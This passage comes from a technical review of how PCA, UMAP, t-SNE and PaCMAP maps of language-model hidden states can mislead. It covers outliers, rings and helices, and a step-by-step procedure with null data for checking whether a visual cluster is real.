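Since the maps used cosine distance, long vectors could not explain the outliers. Vectors close to zero might explain them, because they can point in almost any direction, but the shortest vector had length 0.87 and the median was 5.73. Ning and colleagues then looked through the first 15 of the 64 passages for one map and found outliers in two.

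- One passage had a single outlier among its 90,068 states. It was the MLP output of block 20 at the period after "Russian Pancakes", a recipe heading.
- The other had 137, all attention outputs of block 19. Of these, 134 belonged to a vertical bar and three to a piece of a ruled line. The same tokens also occurred elsewhere without becoming outliers.

The vertical bars had cosine similarities of about 0.9 with one another, so UMAP was right to place them together. But it also placed the recipe's period almost on top of them, although the period's cosine similarity with one of the bars was only about 0.08. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so the period and that bar were close to unrelated. UMAP had shown cosine distances of 0.1 and 0.92 as nearly zero. The distant clump therefore contained more than one kind of unusual state.

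Maps fitted on 100,000 states often had no outliers, but those fitted on 500,000 nearly always had extreme ones. Ning and colleagues spent a day changing the settings but could not get rid of them. They suggest that a few of the 5.8 million states may cause the outliers whenever the random sample includes them.

This is possible if such states are rare. If there were 33, 95% of the large samples would include at least one, compared with 44% of the small ones. But the two passages alone contained 138 outliers. If each could cause the problem by itself, at least 91% of the small samples would be affected, yet three of the six published maps were not.

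Another possibility is that outliers separate only when the sample contains several similar ones. On average, a large sample would include about 12 of the 137 outliers from the second passage, and a small one only 2. Twelve similar states can be each other's nearest neighbours and form a disconnected piece of the neighbour graph, while two have to link to ordinary states. Counting the graph's disconnected pieces would test this explanation.

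The outliers do not undermine the main finding, because the separation was still visible inside the squeezed cluster. Cropping the plot is a reasonable way to make it readable again, as long as the caption gives the number of points left out.

### How far the evidence goes

PCA cannot push points apart, so the gap in the PCA maps between the averaged attention and MLP outputs is real. The UMAP maps show individual states, but UMAP can turn a small difference into a wide gap, as the impostor datasets showed. Together, the maps support the claim that the two kinds of output differ on average and that individual outputs tend to have neighbours of their own kind, but they do not show how large the difference is compared with the variation within each kind.

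Repeated runs cannot settle that, because an exaggeration built into UMAP would appear every time. Ning and colleagues report no measurements of the separation in the original space, such as:

- how accurately a simple classifier can tell attention from MLP outputs in passages it was not trained on;
- what share of each state's nearest neighbours come from the same kind of component;
- how the distance between the two averages compares with the spread around them.

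They also do not report k-NN recall for their UMAP maps or show maps from t-SNE, TriMap or PaCMAP. They chose UMAP over t-SNE because they believed it preserved global relationships better, but Kobak and Linderman's tests, which gave both methods matching initializations, do not support this.

The apparent separation between attention and MLP outputs could also come from differences between individual components. The LLaMA map combines the outputs of 44 components, two in each of 22 blocks. If each component had its own typical output, the map would contain 44 groups, and colouring them by type could suggest two regions even if the attention components had nothing in common. This explanation is more plausible for GPT-2, because each of its components adds a fixed bias vector to its output. Training a classifier to distinguish attention from MLP outputs in some blocks and testing it on others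 would help to check this. If it still identified attention outputs in the new blocks, those outputs would share something beyond what is specific to each component.

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared attention and MLP outputs using effective rank rather than a two-dimensional map. Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of vectors fills, giving less weight to directions with little spread. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The gap appeared in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

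This is a real difference in the original space, but in spread rather than location. A flat disc through the middle of a ball spans fewer directions than the ball, yet lies inside it. The difference in spread could still contribute to the UMAP pattern, because vectors confined to fewer directions tend to have closer neighbours. Attention outputs might therefore cluster even if they had the same average as MLP outputs.

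The two components also affect the residual stream differently. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that, at one selected layer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, attention raised the stream's effective rank by about 5% and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. Both changes went in the same direction in both models on all three sets of questions. Attention's output is narrower than the MLP's, but it can still raise the rank if it points in directions where the stream has little spread.

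*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) splits each attention and MLP output into a part parallel to the incoming hidden state, which only changes its length, and a perpendicular part, which changes its direction. In Qwen3-1.7B, deleting the perpendicular part of either component's output ruined the model's predictions. Rescaling the parallel part did less damage, though more for the MLP than for attention. These results make it more plausible that attention and the MLP change the hidden state differently, but neither study tested whether their outputs occupy separate regions.

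### Newer models and other mapping methods

Researchers still use two-dimensional maps on newer models, though none of the newer studies described here repeats the map of attention and MLP outputs. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) compares PCA, t-SNE and UMAP maps of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's hidden states for the same dataset in several languages. The states clustered by language in the layers near the input and output, but the languages mixed in the middle layers. The paper interprets the mixing as a sign of more universal representations of meaning.

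Holmström and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about that interpretation. In the middle layers of Qwen3 models, they found that two principal components held 98% of the variation. A classifier given only those two components did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a sentence was in, while one given all the other components was right 96–99% of the time. Their description of the method does not mention removing first tokens, so a few very long states may be one reason why two components held so much of the variation. Either way, languages that overlap in a PCA plot can still be easy to tell apart in the full vectors, because the plot can leave out the directions that distinguish them.

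Other recent papers show simple ways to limit this risk. *Representations in Motion* (2026) uses PCA plots of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every layer only as illustrations and calculates all its measurements in the full space. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports how much of the variance its 2D plots capture. The average over nine tasks was 34%, and the direction that separates true from false statements accounted for as little as 0.5%. Ning and colleagues give no such figure for their PCA maps. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scales residual-stream vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-32B, Gemma-3-27B and other models to unit length before analysing them, as Ning and colleagues did for some of their maps.

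UMAP and t-SNE are the usual nonlinear methods. Goodfire's *stories in space* uses UMAP to plot the average activations for emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. *VL-InterpreT* (2022), an earlier tool for models that combine images and text, makes a separate t-SNE map for each layer after leaving out common function words and background parts of the image. Because the maps are separate, a token's change in position from one map to the next doesn't measure how far its hidden state moved.

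Published maps of language-model hidden states made with TriMap or PaCMAP appear to be rare. The closest examples come from other kinds of network. Wang and colleagues used PaCMAP on activations from the layer before the output of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) used it on the internal states of a network that chooses actions. Evidence about how well TriMap and PaCMAP preserve global structure therefore comes mostly from images, cells and artificial shapes. Their behaviour on data with very long first-token vectors and dominant dimensions has yet to be tested.

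## Rings, helices and other continuous shapes

Researchers claim that attention and MLP outputs form separate groups. They also claim that hidden states form continuous shapes, such as a ring for the days of the week or a helix for positions in a text. Claims about shapes depend on the order and spacing of points along the whole shape, which a map can get wrong even if it keeps every group together.

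### A curve that was already flat

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on a two-dimensional curve. Only PaCMAP reliably recovered its overall shape. t-SNE and UMAP distorted the curve with every initialization tested, even PCA, which started them with the correct shape at a different scale because it only rotates two-dimensional data.

A map can keep every point's nearest neighbours and still bend the overall shape, because neighbour relations constrain only points that are close together. For example, if a straight line of 101 points, spaced one unit apart, is bent into three quarters of a circle, every point keeps the same 10 nearest neighbours, so k-NN recall is 100%. But the two ends, which were 100 units apart, are now 30 apart, closer to each other than to the middle of the line, which is 39 units from each. A reader would see a nearly closed ring, although the data lie on a straight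 line.

Tears barely affect recall either. If a map cuts the same line once, only points within five places of the cut lose neighbours, and they lose 30 of the 1,010 neighbour relations, or 3%. With 10,000 points the loss would be 0.03%. A list of the neighbours that are farthest apart in the map shows a tear much better than an average score does.

### A serpent in a UMAP map

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to follow a small transformer through its training. The model has 3 million parameters, no MLPs, and two attention layers, each with eight heads that work in parallel. For each token, the researchers computed 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head.

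A susceptibility is calculated from many small random changes to one head's weights. It measures whether the changes that make the model worse overall also make it especially bad at predicting a given token. If they do, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict. Mapping vectors of susceptibilities raises the same problems as mapping hidden states.

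The map of 260,000 tokens showed a long, thin body, which Wang, Baker and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent" because different kinds of token form coloured stripes along it. Tokens that most heads suppress lie at the serpent's head, and tokens that most heads support lie at its tail. The belly contains induction tokens, which repeat a sequence from earlier in the text, such as "cat" in a second "the cat". A "spacing fin" sticking out of the lower back consists of spaces that follow other spaces, and the number of preceding spaces increases towards its edge.

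They acknowledge that UMAP distorts global structure, but argue that this does not undermine their findings, which are large-scale and depend on which points are close together in both the map and the original 16 dimensions. They varied n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear at every setting. Three more models, trained from different random starts, gave similar bodies.

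The large size of a shape in a UMAP map is a poor reason to trust it, because UMAP preserves large-scale arrangement least well. As with the attention and MLP maps, repetition across settings and models rules out chance but not a distortion caused by UMAP itself. Measurements made outside the map are better evidence, and that evidence varies from feature to feature.

| Feature of the map | Evidence in the original 16 numbers |
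|---|---|
| Long, thin body | The first principal component holds 95.2% of the variance and the second 2.6% |
| Induction tokens on the belly | They separate from other tokens along the second component |
| Spacing fin | Average susceptibilities change with the number of preceding spaces, but a three-dimensional PCA plot shows no fin |
| Fin breaking off during training and rejoining | No direct measurement, and two of the four models show no such break |

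The serpent's long body reflects a real feature of the data, which spread about six times as far along the first component as along the second. But random points with the same variances would probably also give a long, thin UMAP map, though without the stripes. Wang, Baker and colleagues do not report a map of such points. The serpent's bends add no information to the straight line above.

The fin is harder to judge. In a plot of the first three principal components, which hold 98.4% of the variance, its tokens lie in the middle of the serpent's head. Whatever separates them must lie mostly in the remaining 1.6%. The fin may reflect a real difference that those three components leave out, but its size in the UMAP plot exaggerates that difference.

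Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has developed a way to distinguish and count spaces, though they cannot yet explain how it works. A token with 300 spaces before it is also at least 300 tokens into its passage, so position may account for part of the gradient. Comparing it with other tokens at the same position would help separate the two explanations.

### Circles for days and months

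Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found rings without using a neighbour map. They started from the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A ring spans a plane, and because sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty on every direction they use, they tend to cover that plane with many similar directions, each representing one part of the ring.

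They therefore grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and looked at the results with PCA. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first showed how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

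Two statistical tests checked whether a plane really held one two-dimensional feature:

- Separability. If some rotation makes the two coordinates statistically independent, the plane holds two separate features. On a ring, each coordinate narrows down the other.
- Mixture. If most points lie close to a single line, the plane may combine features that are never active together. On a ring, few points do.

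Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th on a combined score. Combining the tests differently moved the months down to 105th. The tests narrowed the search, but Engels and colleagues still recognised the circles by eye.

The study gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" to find out whether they use the circles. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 day problems and 10 month problems, about as many as guessing would get. So a ring in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

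For Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues intervened on the hidden state at the day or month token:

1. They reduced the hidden states to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that places each day or month on a circle.
2. They moved the state to another day's place on the circle.
3. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts.

In the early layers, this pushed the model towards the answer for the other day almost as strongly as replacing the whole hidden state did. It usually worked better than replacing all five components. Mistral's answer followed the angle at positions tested all over the plane, including distances from the centre that do not normally occur.

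The probe's fit is weak evidence for a ring, because a probe with five inputs can fit a circle fairly well to many arrangements of seven points. The autoencoder's plane is stronger evidence, because its training didn't use the order of the days. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the state within that plane changed the gap between the two answers' scores to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted probe (lower means a stronger effect). At layer 6, the layer 8 plane reached −2.32, while the layer 8 probe had no effect.

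### A ring or seven separate places

Studies disagree on whether the ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's hidden state towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the ring also represented the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* and reached a different conclusion. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B.

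Gupta and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each day of the week and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. The fitting produced the parts of the curve between the days, so separate evidence was needed that the model uses those parts. To test this, they moved the hidden state at layer 2 around the curve in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Another group had reported smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues found those only when they changed the hidden state near the output.

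The time of day mostly lay outside the ring. With prompts such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the hour moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused similar shifts. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the ring, from "early" towards "late", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

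When a prompt left two days equally likely, the state moved 21–27% closer to the centre, usually along the line from the centre to one of the days, and did not settle in the gap between them.

A plot can hide such gaps when the states come from ordinary web text. Across thousands of excerpts ending in a weekday, the states for one day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, enough to blur the boundaries between days. Gupta and colleagues then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for every day, and subtracted the average of their states, which removed the shift that the surrounding text had caused in the whole ring. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven clusters appeared.

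Separate places are easier to find with weekday names because there are only seven of them. A continuous quantity such as colour might give a different result. Gupta and colleagues also note that the output scores of weekday words explain part of the staircase. They cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute.

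### GPT-2's helix

GPT-2 learns one vector for each position in its input and adds it to the token's vector before the first block. Adam Scherlis (2022) and Adam Yedidia (2023) found that these position vectors form a helix. Ning and colleagues later looked for the same shape in the hidden states of the middle blocks.

They averaged the states over passages and layers, and scaled them to length 1 so they could keep the first state, which was very long. They chose PCA because UMAP does not meaningfully preserve geometric shapes. Because a helix doesn't fit in a plane, they kept six components and plotted all 15 pairs. Every plot showed a clear wavy pattern along the positions, and skipping the scaling made almost no difference.

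LLaMA rotates vectors inside each attention head by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding position vectors. Its early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud, and the pattern disappeared in the later components. Ning and colleagues point out that the tail may come from the rotation or from the growing amount of earlier text that attention draws on.

### Waves and horseshoes from PCA

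PCA is a better choice than UMAP for a helix, but it can produce wave-like components from data that contain no oscillations, as *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that these components appear when signals are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another. A few slow waves can describe almost anything that changes gradually, so very different datasets can have similar components.

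The simplest example is a random walk of many small steps in thousands of dimensions. From start to finish, the first principal component of its path traces half a cycle of a cosine, the second a full cycle, and the third one and a half cycles. They account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the first component against the second is a parabola, often called a horseshoe. Plots of later pairs are looping Lissajous curves. The projection is accurate, but a reader may wrongly take the bend for a turning point halfway through the walk.

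The 15 wavy plots of GPT-2's positions could therefore come from a helix or from a smooth drift. Distances between the full vectors can separate the two. For a helix of radius R that rises by h per turn, the squared distance between two positions t turns apart is

4R² sin²(πt) + h²t²

If a helix has radius R = 10 and rises h = 10 units per turn, the distance between positions half a turn apart is 20.6 units, while the distance between positions a full turn apart is 10. In a random walk, the average distance between positions keeps growing with the number of steps between them. Ning and colleagues do not report this comparison.

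*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how text can produce both rings and waves. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that if it depends only on that distance, word vectors trained on co-occurrence counts form a closed loop. The loop's components come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same frequency and variance. An open sequence, such as historical years, gives components with different frequencies. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of language models both matched the predictions. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those between musical chords.

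The vectors for the months still formed a ring after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, because the use of many other words also varies with the season. So a ring can be a real feature of the vectors but reflect only word statistics, not a special mechanism for calendar arithmetic.

The next table compares a ring with a random walk.

| Property | Closed ring | Random walk |
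|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first two components | Equal | First about four times the second |
| Cycles completed by each | One and one | Half and one |
| First and last points | As close as any neighbours | Usually among the farthest apart |
| Distance as the gap between points grows | Rises, then falls | Keeps rising on average |

Suitable null data are therefore smooth but open. One can generate random walks or smoothed noise with the same number of points, total variance and similarity between consecutive points as the real sequence. The null data must also go through the same averaging, scaling and PCA. A ring is credible if the distance between its ends, measured in the full vectors, is smaller than in nearly all the null sequences. For a helix, one can compare the dip in distance after a full turn. Shuffling the order of the points is not a suitable alternative because it destroys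 the smoothness, which makes any gradual drift in the real data look remarkable by comparison.

The weekdays form a more complete ring than this null typically produces. A seven-step random walk typically leaves a gap of about 130 degrees between its ends, as seen from the centre, while the widest gap that Gupta and colleagues measured between neighbouring days was 60 degrees. They also confirmed that the shortest round trip through the seven averages in the full space visits the days in calendar order. This supports the order but doesn't show that the ring closes, since seven points in order along a straight line would also pass the check.

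### Matching the method to the shape

| Claimed shape | Method | What to check in the full vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | PCA, including later components | Whether the ends meet, and whether real inputs fill the gaps |
| Helix | PCA with several pairs of components | Whether distances dip after each full turn |
| Open curve or gradual change | PCA, with PaCMAP as a second view | Whether distances grow along the curve |
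| Body with branches or fins | PaCMAP or UMAP beside PCA | Whether the branch has its own neighbours, and how far it lies from the body |
| Order among close neighbours only | t-SNE or UMAP | Whether the map has separated any close neighbours |

PCA suits rings and helices because a linear projection cannot tear them or add bends. It can still miss a ring that lies outside the leading components. In the prompts with clock times, the first component followed the hour, and the weekday ring appeared only in the second and third. A plot of the first two would have shown the ring edge-on.

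PaCMAP has the best record of the four methods on curves, but the evidence comes from its developers' tests on simple shapes. t-SNE and UMAP are useful for finding which states lie next to each other along a curve, but their plots are poor evidence that the curve closes, bends or breaks.

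## A procedure for checking a visual pattern

A gap or cluster on a map can come from the data, or from the method, its settings or its random numbers. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers on unreliable maps and treats distortion, poor settings and instability as separate problems. No single check covers all three. The six steps below start with the claim, continue with quick checks, and end with tests that need no map, which provide the strongest evidence.

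Every step uses the same invented example. A researcher feeds 1,000 legal and 1,000 medical sentences to a language model and records the hidden state at each sentence's last token, a vector of 768 numbers. UMAP shows two clumps at both layer 2 and layer 8. Each clump is 74% one topic at layer 2 and 99% one topic at layer 8.

Layer 8 contains two groups, though the researcher doesn't know this. Layer 2 contains a single stretched cloud, with the legal sentences towards one end because they are longer.

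### Step 1: State the claim without the map

"The map shows two clusters" describes the page. The researcher needs a statement about the 768 numbers, and there are several candidates:

- Most of a state's nearest neighbours come from the same topic.
- Fewer states lie between the two groups than a single cloud would have there.
- The topics differ on average.
- The model uses the difference when it predicts the next word.

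A gap in the plot suggests all four statements, but each can be true without the others. Two groups can differ on average and still overlap heavily. In the example, the researcher combines the first two statements by claiming that the states form two separate groups, one for each topic.

The researcher should also write down which results would count against the claim, and set aside 400 new sentences before making more maps. A pattern noticed in 2,000 states will usually look a little weaker in new ones, because it stood out partly by chance. The pattern can't be tested until someone can restate it without words like "island" or "bridge".

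### Step 2: Repeat over seeds and subsamples

UMAP's starting positions and repulsion are partly random, and parallel processing can add variation. Running UMAP about 20 times with different seeds shows how much the layout varies. A pattern that appears in only some of the runs is probably due to chance.

A pattern that appears with every seed is only weak evidence of real structure, because changing the seed leaves the neighbour graph almost unchanged. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On one artificial dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. But on points from a three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters, the maps were almost identical and all showed the same false dense and sparse patches.

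The remedy is to change the data slightly before each run. Nylund and colleagues found that adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patches with little effect on quality scores. Adding more noise or leaving out some points worsened local scores but generally improved several global ones. They then aligned the maps by rotating and rescaling them, and took the median position of each point. The median map scored about as well as single runs, so its main benefit is the accompanying record of how much each point moved. They suggest five ways to draw this variation, including ellipses around the points and a row of maps from the most typical to the least. They haven't yet tested which one readers understand best.

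You can also compare two runs numerically. *ibUMAP* measures the overlap between each point's 15 nearest neighbours in the two maps, and the rank correlation between distances. But the clusters an algorithm finds can change even when two layouts look alike, so it also helps to count how often the same states end up in the same cluster.

Stability is a poor way to choose between methods. McInnes and colleagues reported in *UMAP* that maps of subsamples were much more stable with UMAP than with t-SNE, but Kobak and Linderman's matched tests showed that such results depend strongly on the starting positions.

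In the example, both layers show two clumps with all 20 seeds. The researcher then maps 20 random subsamples of 1,600 states. Layer 8 shows two clumps every time. Layer 2 shows them in 17 of the 20 maps, which is only a mild warning.

A stable cluster can still contain badly placed points. To find them, *GhostUMAP2* (Jung, Fujiwara and Jo, 2025) attaches several copies, or "ghosts", to each point in a single UMAP run. A ghost has the same original vector as its point but starts up to a distance r away and gets different random repulsion. Ghosts don't affect the real points. A point is (r, d)-stable if all its ghosts finish within a distance d of it.

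In a map of clothing photographs, one dress was placed among the trousers, while some of its ghosts were among the trousers and others among the dresses. Nine of its nearest neighbours in the data were trousers and five were dresses, so the photograph itself was ambiguous. When d is a tenth of the map's width, about 1% of points are typically unstable. Ghosts, like the leave-one-out scores in the section on image-classifier features, cannot be used to detect a whole cluster in the wrong place.

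Of the 2,000 states, 12 are unstable at layer 8 and 140 are unstable at layer 2. Most of the 140 are in the narrow part between the clumps.

### Step 3: Change the neighbours, the distance and the preprocessing

The researcher now varies n_neighbors (perplexity in t-SNE) over a wide range, such as 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500. A pattern that appears at only one value is suspect, but even a real pattern may disappear at either extreme.

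If the data points have labels, the researcher can check the neighbour graph before plotting anything. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* proposes two scores. A point's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label. Its recall measures how well links connect it to the other points with its label. The lenient version of recall requires only a chain of links through points with that label, while the strict version requires a direct link to every one of them.

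One test used three well-separated groups of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each group into many small clusters. At a perplexity of 5, precision and lenient recall were both perfect. Precision fell to 0.92 at 80 and to 0.37 at 149, where most of the link weight went to points in other groups.

The scores can also show whether a fault lies in the graph or in the layout. On data describing 19,029 nerve fibres in eight bundles, UMAP drew one bundle as two pieces with another bundle between them. The split came from the layout, because recall for that bundle was very high, meaning the graph did link its fibres, and a second run with the same settings drew it in one piece. In a dataset of six human activities, the graph itself mixed two activities with each other and three others among themselves, so no layout of that graph could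 be expected to show six clean clusters.

Researchers can also use the scores to choose a perplexity. For the nerve fibres, t-SNE's default of 30 split the bundles into pieces, and the scores suggested 606. One bundle needed 1,331 to become connected, but other bundles moved together at such high values, so no single perplexity suited them all. If researchers choose the perplexity whose map best fits the labels, they cannot then use that fit as evidence.

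Chau, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* that UMAP users usually look at the map and overlook the graph it is built from.

Next, the researcher varies the distance measure and the preprocessing, comparing Euclidean with cosine distance and standardised with raw values. It also helps to make the map with and without the preliminary PCA step, and to remove states with unusually large norms or isolated outliers like those in the LLaMA maps. If one of these changes removes the pattern, a narrower claim may still be true. For example, if clusters disappear when the researcher deletes one dimension, they depend on that dimension.

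In the example, the two clumps at both layers remain after every change of distance and preprocessing. With n_neighbors at 15, layer 8 has a precision of 0.98 and a lenient recall of 1. Layer 2 has a precision of only 0.62, and its clumps merge into one long clump when n_neighbors reaches 150.

### Step 4: Change the method and the starting positions

The researcher plots the same states with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP. They should run the last three first from the same PCA layout, rescaled to suit each program, and then from random positions. They should also turn off PaCMAP's own reduction to 100 dimensions so that all the methods get the same input. If the clumps appear only from the PCA start, their separation in the plot may come from PCA rather than the neighbour graph.

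At layer 8, all four methods show two clumps regardless of initialisation. At layer 2, t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP show two clumps when initialised with PCA, and t-SNE and UMAP also show them with random initialisations. PCA itself shows one long cloud without a gap.

Three of the four methods, t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP, seem to support the pattern at layer 2, but they can share errors because they all work from lists of nearest neighbours. A weak spot or misleading hub in those lists affects all three. They can also start from the same PCA layout, and each can draw a small difference in distance as a wide gap.

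Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15% of datasets without clusters have a weak spot in the neighbour graph, and that each method draws a false gap in 90% of those datasets and in 5% of the others. A single method then draws a false gap in 18% of all the datasets, and all three do so in 11%. If the methods failed independently, all three would do so in only 0.6%. Agreement among the three methods is therefore much weaker evidence that a gap is real than it seems.

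A PCA plot of the individual states is more independent evidence, because PCA uses no neighbour lists and cannot widen a gap. But it should not count as extra support for the other maps if they were all initialised from it.

A pattern missing from one map may still be in the data, because the methods preserve different things. For example, PaCMAP failed to show the boundaries between handwritten digits.

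Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*, give examples from a language model. Their program draws the hidden states of one word at each layer of BERT, links each occurrence from layer to layer, and shows clusters and nearest neighbours from the original space on top of the map. They compared PCA with Aligned UMAP, a version of UMAP that keeps successive maps in similar positions. A computational linguist used the program to study three ambiguous words:

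| Word | PCA | Aligned UMAP | Original space |
|---|---|---|---|
| "strike", middle layers | Many nearest neighbours in different clusters | Three distinct clusters | States tended to belong to the same three groups |
| "cell", several layers | Separated biological cells from prison cells | Drew both close together, though still distinguishable | Quality scores were fairly good for both maps |
| "post", early layers | Not used | Several distinct clusters | Almost all states very similar, in one large cluster |

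Aligned UMAP gave the better picture of "strike", but PCA showed a difference between the uses of "cell" more clearly. For "post", Aligned UMAP turned tiny differences into clusters and put many nearest neighbours in different clusters. In each case, the original vectors helped to determine which picture was more accurate. The quality scores could also be misleading. One low score for "cell" was caused by the program that grouped the points, not by the map. The evidence is limited to three words and one linguist, but it shows why agreement among most methods is a poor test of whether a pattern is real.

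Sometimes methods disagree about a point because it belongs in two places. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) proposes drawing such a point twice. The method first removes redundant links from UMAP's neighbour graph. It then takes the part of the graph within two links of a point and removes the point itself. If what remains falls into separate pieces, the point was the only connection between them, and the method places a copy of it in each piece that has strong enough links to it.

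One test used 5,000 photographs of house numbers and the 512 values that a classifier computed for each. The classifier had mistaken one photograph of a 1 for a 7, and ordinary UMAP placed it only among the 7s. The new map also placed a copy of it among the 1s, which showed that the photograph was more ambiguous than the ordinary map suggested. Trustworthiness and continuity could not pick out such points because their scores were spread over the whole range.

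This method finds isolated connections but misses broad ones. If many states lie between two groups, they are neighbours of one another, and removing one leaves the rest connected. Van der Hoorn and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't flag these states. In the example, it splits nine states at layer 8 but only two at layer 2, where hundreds of states fill the space between the clumps, so a low count is not evidence of a clean gap.

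### Step 5: Run the same pipeline on null data

Null data show what the pipeline draws when the claimed pattern is absent. Each kind removes something different.

| Null data | What they keep | What they destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled columns | The values in each dimension | Relations between dimensions, and with them the original neighbours |
| Gaussian with the same covariance | The average, and the variance in every direction | Gaps, curves, separate groups and unusually long states |
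| Permuted labels | Every hidden state and the whole map | The link between states and labels |
| Untrained network | The texts, the tokens and the architecture | Everything the network learned in training |

The null data have to go through every step applied to the real data, including the choice of settings. Suppose a false gap appears in 10% of null maps at any one setting, and the researcher tries 12 settings and keeps the clearest map. If results at different settings were independent, at least one of 12 null maps would show a false gap 72% of the time. They are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the researcher still has to try the same 12 settings on each null dataset and keep the clearest map.

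The researcher shuffles each of the 768 columns separately, so each row mixes numbers from different sentences. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) uses data shuffled this way as a baseline for judging individual cells. The method measures each cell's distances on the map to its original neighbours and to its map neighbours. The correlation between the two ordered lists is the cell's score. A cell is "dubious" if its score is in the range of the lowest 5% of scores from shuffled data.

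On a t-SNE map of 24,985 hydra cells at a perplexity of 40, 4.77% of the cells were dubious. Neurons of one type formed two clusters with hardly distinguishable gene activity, and one of these clusters consisted of dubious cells. At a perplexity of 230, the share of dubious cells fell to 0.51% and the two clusters merged.

Shuffling is good at exposing badly placed points, but it is too easy a test for clusters, because real hidden states nearly always have correlated dimensions and any correlation can make their map look different from the shuffled one. If the clusters still appear after shuffling, they probably come from a single dimension with two separate ranges of values.

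**A Gaussian with the same covariance.** This null is one cloud, stretched in the same directions and by the same amounts as the data. It tests whether there is a gap or only a long shape. A test called SigClust, improved by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, makes the comparison without a map:

1. Split the data into two groups with 2-means, which places two centres so that the squared distances from the points to their nearest centre are as small as possible.
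2. Divide the variation within the groups by the total variation. The result is the cluster index, and a lower value means tighter groups.
3. Estimate the variance in each principal direction.
4. Draw many datasets of the same size from a Gaussian with those variances, and calculate the index for each.
5. See how often the null index is as low as the real one.

For one large Gaussian cloud, the expected index is

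1 − (2/π) × λ₁ / Σλ

where λ₁ is the variance in the leading direction and Σλ is the total. In the example, the leading direction has 20% of the variance at both layers, so the expected index is 0.873. To beat it, the difference between the two groups has to account for more than 2/π, or 64%, of the variance in that direction. At layer 8 it accounts for 90%, which gives an index of 0.82.

The researcher draws 100 datasets of each kind. The variances are the same at both layers, so the researcher can use the same null data for both.

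| Score | Layer 8 | Layer 2 | Shuffled columns | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster index, original space | 0.820 | 0.870 | About 0.99 | 0.864 to 0.881 |
| Silhouette of the two clumps on the UMAP map | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.47 to 0.61 |

At layer 2, the two apparent clumps are much clearer in the real states than in the shuffled data. But UMAP draws two clumps about as clearly from a single stretched Gaussian cloud, so the plot no longer supports the claim that layer 2 has two separate groups. The pattern at layer 8 passes the check.

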